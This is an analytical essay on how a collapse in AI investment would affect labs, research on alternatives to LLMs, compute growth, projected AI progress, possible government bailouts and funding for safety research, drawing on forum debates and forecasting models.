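### Do the large labs already cover the alternatives?

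Google DeepMind has a large world-model project, and its Genie 3 turns a written description into an interactive scene that lasts a few minutes. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new designs. If Anthropic spent 5% of its research budget on methods other than LLMs, that would be almost $1bn a year, about as much as LeCun has raised in total. Outsiders don't know what percentage each lab actually spends on such methods. A large lab can also drop this work quickly when it needs the chips for its next product.

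LLMs now use several ideas from rival approaches. Labs train them by trial and error, let them run programs and connect them to proof checkers. It's less clear that LLMs have acquired a world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. Later, another team trained models on taxi directions in New York. Transformer describes how these gave almost perfect directions even though their internal street map was full of impossible roads. When the team closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A system that had learned the real map could have found another route. The models in both experiments were tiny by today's standards, so frontier models may well do better.

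Investors have funded some alternatives to LLMs before seeing results. AMI raised over $1bn without any plans to generate revenue, and Ineffable had no product. Investors seem to have paid for the founders' reputations. Some people defend the concentration of money on LLMs by saying that capital follows results, which describes Anthropic's customers well but these investors poorly. In March AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. This suggests that investors are willing to look beyond LLMs, but an unknown researcher with a better idea might still find nobody to fund it.

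The boom makes compute cheaper over time but can raise its price in the short run. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so an experiment that costs $10m today would cost about $1.4m in five years. Alternatives that run on these chips benefit from development funded by spending on LLMs, as neural networks once benefited from chips developed for video games. In the short run, though, small labs compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same machines. After the autumn rise in the B200's rental price, for example, a fixed budget bought 28% fewer hours.

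### Would a crash help them?

World Labs chose to join AMD seven months after raising $1bn, saying it needed to scale up and get closer to the hardware (World Labs, 2026). AMD is paying $8.2bn in shares, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). If the deal fixed the number of shares and AMD's share price fell by a quarter, as the main index of chip makers did in October and November, World Labs' owners would get only about $6.2bn. Nvidia and AMD were both already investors in World Labs. Money from the AI boom has therefore been funding some rival approaches, and a crash in chip shares would make such investments and takeovers less likely.

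Most of the start-ups in the table have little or no revenue, which makes them more vulnerable than Anthropic when investors leave. Those that have just raised $1bn could keep going for a while. A lab with $1bn that spends $120m a year on staff and $180m on chips would last three years and four months. If a crash halved the rent of chips, it would last four years and nine months, and it could hire people who had lost their jobs elsewhere. A lab with $13.5m might have to close before it could benefit from cheaper chips or hire those people.

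Funding for other approaches would also depend on why investors had left. If they left because LLMs had stopped improving, some would look for another approach, much as DARPA began to fund neural networks when expert systems were losing favour. If rising interest rates or bad debts caused the crash, investors would have no reason to prefer LeCun to OpenAI and would probably cut back on both. The autumn slump looks more like the second case, since investors were worried about cash and debt.

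New AI labs were still raising money in mid-November. Eleven days after the worst day of the slump, two Stanford professors announced that their lab, Noeri, had raised $110m from investors including Nvidia to build AI that improves itself (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). However, investors often agree to a round weeks before it is announced, so they may have agreed to this one before the worst day.

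Universities might gain more than start-ups, because professors' salaries don't depend on venture capital. At $8.92 an hour per chip, a $100,000 grant rents eight B200 chips for about two months, or about four if rents halved. But if the crash also caused a recession, governments might cut research grants, as Britain's did after the Lighthill report.

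## What would a funding collapse do to AI progress?

Somebody would keep training large models even if most investors left. If a single lab failed, the field would probably lose a few months of progress. If spending stopped growing everywhere for three years, the field might lose one to two and a half years. Which labs survived would depend on whether the cloud companies kept building data centers.

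### One lab fails and a richer company buys it

OpenAI is the large lab most likely to run out of cash, and Microsoft could probably afford to take it over. Microsoft's free cash flow in the third quarter was equivalent to about $74bn a year, and OpenAI expects to burn $40bn in 2027. But if OpenAI's revenue only doubled that year, it would burn $75bn, which would use up all of Microsoft's free cash flow.

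If a lab ran out of money, its staff could move to another company within days. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at the company, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. The new employer wouldn't need to buy the lab. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller lab, and reportedly paid about $650m, mainly for a licence to its models.

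A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in files that a new owner can copy. An October 2025 agreement lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032, so Microsoft would probably keep access even if Amazon bought OpenAI.

The hardest part of buying OpenAI would be its compute contracts, which a buyer would take on if it bought the company before bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company reject contracts, which turns its suppliers into creditors. A buyer might therefore prefer to wait for bankruptcy, then take the models and staff and leave Oracle and its lenders with much of the loss. But the best researchers might leave in the meantime. OpenAI rents most of its chips, so they would stay where they are and their owners would look for new customers.

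OpenAI's research might lose half a year to departures and reorganisation. Anthropic and Google would continue their research, hire some of the people who left and perhaps rent some of the chips OpenAI had been using.

But the failure could spread. Suppliers would have to write down their stakes in OpenAI, and the technology blogger dshr (2026) points out that such losses would amplify a crash. In the LessWrong post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025) expects other labs to fall too, because they all rely on investors' belief in future returns. A commenter, Knight Lee, replied that one lab's failure mostly moves the expected profits to another, but still gave a 25% chance of a cascading crash when OpenAI and others run out of money.

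### All the independent labs lose their investors

If no independent lab could raise money, Google, Meta and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) would still train large models with money from their other businesses. In a comment on another LessWrong post, *Finance and AI Timelines*, Mitchell Porter suggested that frontier AI development might then continue only inside such companies or with state backing.

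He wrote that in 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller. Anthropic could now carry on without new investors, while OpenAI would have to cut its spending by more than half.

Even OpenAI could keep a lot of compute if it lost its investors. A reply to the LessWrong question *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains* estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $10bn to $15bn a year, and that a lab with $100bn of revenue could afford about 5 gigawatts. At that ratio, Anthropic's third-quarter sales would support 3.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's would support 2. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the loss would set its compute back by roughly a year. The reply also notes that the trend in training compute would require 5 gigawatts for a single training system by 2028, which labs funded only by sales could not afford.

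If a lab's shares lost value, its researchers might leave for Google or Meta, but the lab would keep its model weights and go on selling access to its models. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Remmelt's post, argued that labs can cut training and research quickly, so a slowdown mostly hurts the cloud companies, whose data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. Remmelt called this a solid point, but it has become less true since then, because Anthropic has long compute contracts and would have to keep paying the old price if rents fell.

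*Finance and AI Timelines* predicts that investors who want profits will push labs to build products, which will slow research towards human-level AI. It expected an automated AI researcher to be an especially unattractive product. But the coding agents that labs now sell also speed up the labs' own research, so building products conflicts less with research than it seemed to in 2025.

### The cloud companies cut back too

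Google could still pay for large training runs if it built far fewer data centres. A $10bn run would take about 6% of the cash its operations brought in over the past year. Anthropic could also keep training, at least until its cash ran low. Suppliers might not deliver all the capacity they had promised, but Anthropic pays only for the capacity it receives under its main cloud contracts.

Many engineers would lose their jobs, and smaller labs would probably sell their weights or license them cheaply. Installed chips would keep working. Suppose the world's AI compute tripled last year to 100 units, about 67 of them new. If companies then halve their spending on chips, but each dollar buys 49% more performance every year, they add about 50 units in the first year, 74 in the second and 110 in the third. Total compute would more than triple in three years, to 334 units, if we ignore the few old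 chips that wear out.

A cutback could also lead to further cutbacks. One commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* described a cycle in which model progress slows, investors leave, labs cut costs, and progress slows further.

### How much slower progress would be

Suppose a lab's spending stays flat for three years. Its effective compute still grows 5.2-fold a year (1.49-fold from better chips and 3.5-fold from better algorithms), instead of 17.5-fold at the recent trend. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the pace of progress falls to

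(ln 1.49 + ln 3.5) / (ln 5 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.58

of what it was. But a shortage of compute might slow the algorithms too. Whitfill and colleagues model this as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is how far algorithms multiply the value of compute, E is the compute available for experiments, and the positive constants β and λ set how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much experiments help. In the long run, algorithms then improve only as fast as growth in E allows, and overall progress is proportional to the growth of compute. With flat spending, it falls to ln 1.49 / ln 5, or 25% of the old pace.

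The table shows how much progress three years would bring, measured in years of progress at the recent rate. The middle row uses the slower growth implied by forecasts of chip and energy supply to 2030. That growth is plausible if only the independent labs lose their investors.

| Growth in compute | Compute after three years | Progress if algorithms keep their pace | Progress if algorithms slow with compute |
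|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year (recent trend) | 125 times | 3 years | 3 years |
| 2.6-fold a year | 18 times | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.49-fold a year (flat spending) | 3.3 times | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |

If AI models can complete ten-hour software tasks today and that length keeps doubling every four months, in three years they will complete tasks of 5,120 hours (about two and a half years of full-time work). With flat spending, the length would reach 366 hours (about nine weeks of full-time work) if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, but only 47 hours if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

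Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to the slowdown implied by OpenAI's 2025 spending plans. Under that slowdown, they predict that AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. If the gains from compute also flatten as models grow, as they did slightly in the team's experiments, the delay for even one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts progress by 45% instead of 50%. The predicted dates are already too late, because task length has recently grown faster than the team assumed. The model also rules out AI that speeds up its own development without more compute.

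Several papers from the autumn of 2026 assume that AI does exactly that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, for instance, starts from the observation that much AI research is software engineering, which AI can do itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts. In between,

pace = φ(F) · (x · K)^½

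where F is capability, φ(F) is how productive a model of that capability is at research, K is total compute and x is the share that goes to research. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, and a model at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as one at the start with the same compute.

These papers study deliberate slowdowns, but the same equation applies to a shortage of money. In the scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the whole period takes 18 months at full speed. It would take 32 months if compute stopped growing at the start, or 25 months if spending stayed flat but chips kept improving. The same progress would take more than five years under the proportional rule used by Whitfill's team.

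### Why people disagree about a crash

The estimates of 25 months and five years differ because they are based on different assumptions about what happens to progress when compute stops growing. In the papers that assume AI does the research, progress continues on a fixed stock of chips and even speeds up as the AI improves. In the model by Whitfill's team, ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress on a fixed stock slows towards zero. Much of the online debate about a crash is also about whether progress would continue without more chips.

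In *AI stocks could crash* (2024), Benjamin Todd wrote that a 50% fall in AI shares might push back his estimate for transformative AI by a couple of years. One reader objected that AI depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of researchers, so a crash would slow it much more than the dotcom crash slowed the internet. Todd replied that shares can crash without investment falling much, and that past investment has already secured a couple of years of compute growth. He conceded that companies now rely more on debt. The reader came to think a downward spiral was less likely.

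Mowshowitz expects even less effect. In *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble*, written in October 2025, he gave about a 25% chance that within the next few years the Nasdaq would fall by 20% and stay down for six months. He thought that such a fall, which would be larger than the slump of autumn 2026, would usually slow AI progress only slightly. One reader asked how, when labs need to raise huge sums for data centres. Another answered that governments could pay instead. Porter goes further. He thinks today's chips and software already have large untapped abilities, and that brute scaling is the "dumbest way" to superintelligence.

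On the other side, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* argues that the end of easy money would bottleneck training. Forecasters would then have to change their predicted dates a lot, especially if they expect human-level AI to come from straightforward scaling.

For now, the evidence supports a position between these views. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic suggests the delay would be short. But models are still poor at inventing new methods, and the largest past algorithmic gains helped mainly in big training runs. A collapse in 2027 would probably delay progress more than one after AI had taken over most research.

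### What could cushion the fall

Idle chips would become cheap to rent. A B200 uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so its electricity costs around 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It rented for $8.92 an hour in early December. An owner with no better customer would accept a small fraction of that, although staff and maintenance also cost money. The unsold servers and SpaceX's rent cut in the autumn were early signs. This worries Remmelt, because researchers freed from commercial pressure could use cheap chips to find more efficient designs than today's LLMs.

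A government rescue is possible but far from certain. The United States already owns 10% of Intel. In an interview published in October 2026, Donald Trump ruled out nationalising the labs, but when asked about taking shares in them, he said "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

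OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake in July. If the government paid for new shares at the $1.25tn valuation OpenAI sought in the autumn, the stake would bring in about $62bn, enough for 16 or 17 months at OpenAI's 2026 cash burn rate. But the headline *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) suggests a gift, which would raise no cash. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June Trump presented public ownership as a way to make Americans partners in the AI revolution. No legal mechanism for public ownership existed at the time, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

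Opponents of an AI bailout are organising before anyone has formally proposed one. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that refusing could win the party a lasting majority. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) claims that help is already on its way through a bill full of favours to AI companies. All three come from the same small circle of campaigners, so they don't show how Congress would vote in a crisis.

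AI labs could get defence money without a bailout. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each. $200m would cover less than two days of OpenAI's cash burn, but America's defence budget is around $1tn a year, and 5% of that would cover all of OpenAI's burn for 2026.

Chinese labs depend much less on American investors. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its other businesses and promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380bn yuan (about $53bn) on cloud computing and AI over three years. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and China's government set up an AI fund of about 60bn yuan ($8bn) in early 2025. These labs would keep going, but Alibaba's planned spending averages about $18bn a year, less than a tenth of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026. They also have trouble buying the best chips. Porter thinks the American and Chinese governments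 would both step in if private money ran out, because each would fear losing to the other.

### What happens to safety research

Safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to find dangerous abilities before release. Much of this work happens inside the labs, where it competes for compute with customers and with research on better models, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out. A lab short of money has reason to favour paying customers. In March 2023, Microsoft closed its AI ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. It kept a separate office for responsible AI.

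Safety groups outside the labs rely heavily on donors whose wealth rises and falls with AI shares. Todd's examples are Good Ventures, a foundation that held shares in Meta, and donors with stakes in Anthropic. He warned that such donors might lose half their capital. But those who kept their Anthropic shares are far richer now. The company was worth $61.5bn in spring 2025 and about $1.4tn in early December 2026, so even a 90% fall would leave it worth more than twice as much as in 2025, though new shares have diluted the early holders' stakes.

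Todd also thinks that slower AI progress would partly make up for lost funding, because researchers would have more time. The amount of safety work done before human-level AI arrives is the yearly budget multiplied by the years remaining, so it stays the same if the budget and the pace of progress fall by the same proportion. If flat spending cut the pace to 58% of what it was, safety research could lose 42% of its yearly budget and still do as much work, and if the pace fell to 25%, it could lose 75%. But if AI were already doing the research, and progress expected in 18 months were delayed only to 25 months, a cut of more than about 29% would leave less safety work than before.

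A funding gap can break up teams that take years to rebuild, but a delay gives governments time to write rules. People disagree about whether governments would use that time. Todd expects a crash to make safety advocates look like alarmists and to make new laws harder to pass for some years. Porter thinks a slowdown would give supporters of a pause another chance to push for an agreement between America and China. Remmelt hopes to bring together artists, privacy campaigners and others who already resent AI companies. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that people who work on AI policy should plan for a burst now, since a bubble can form even around an important technology.
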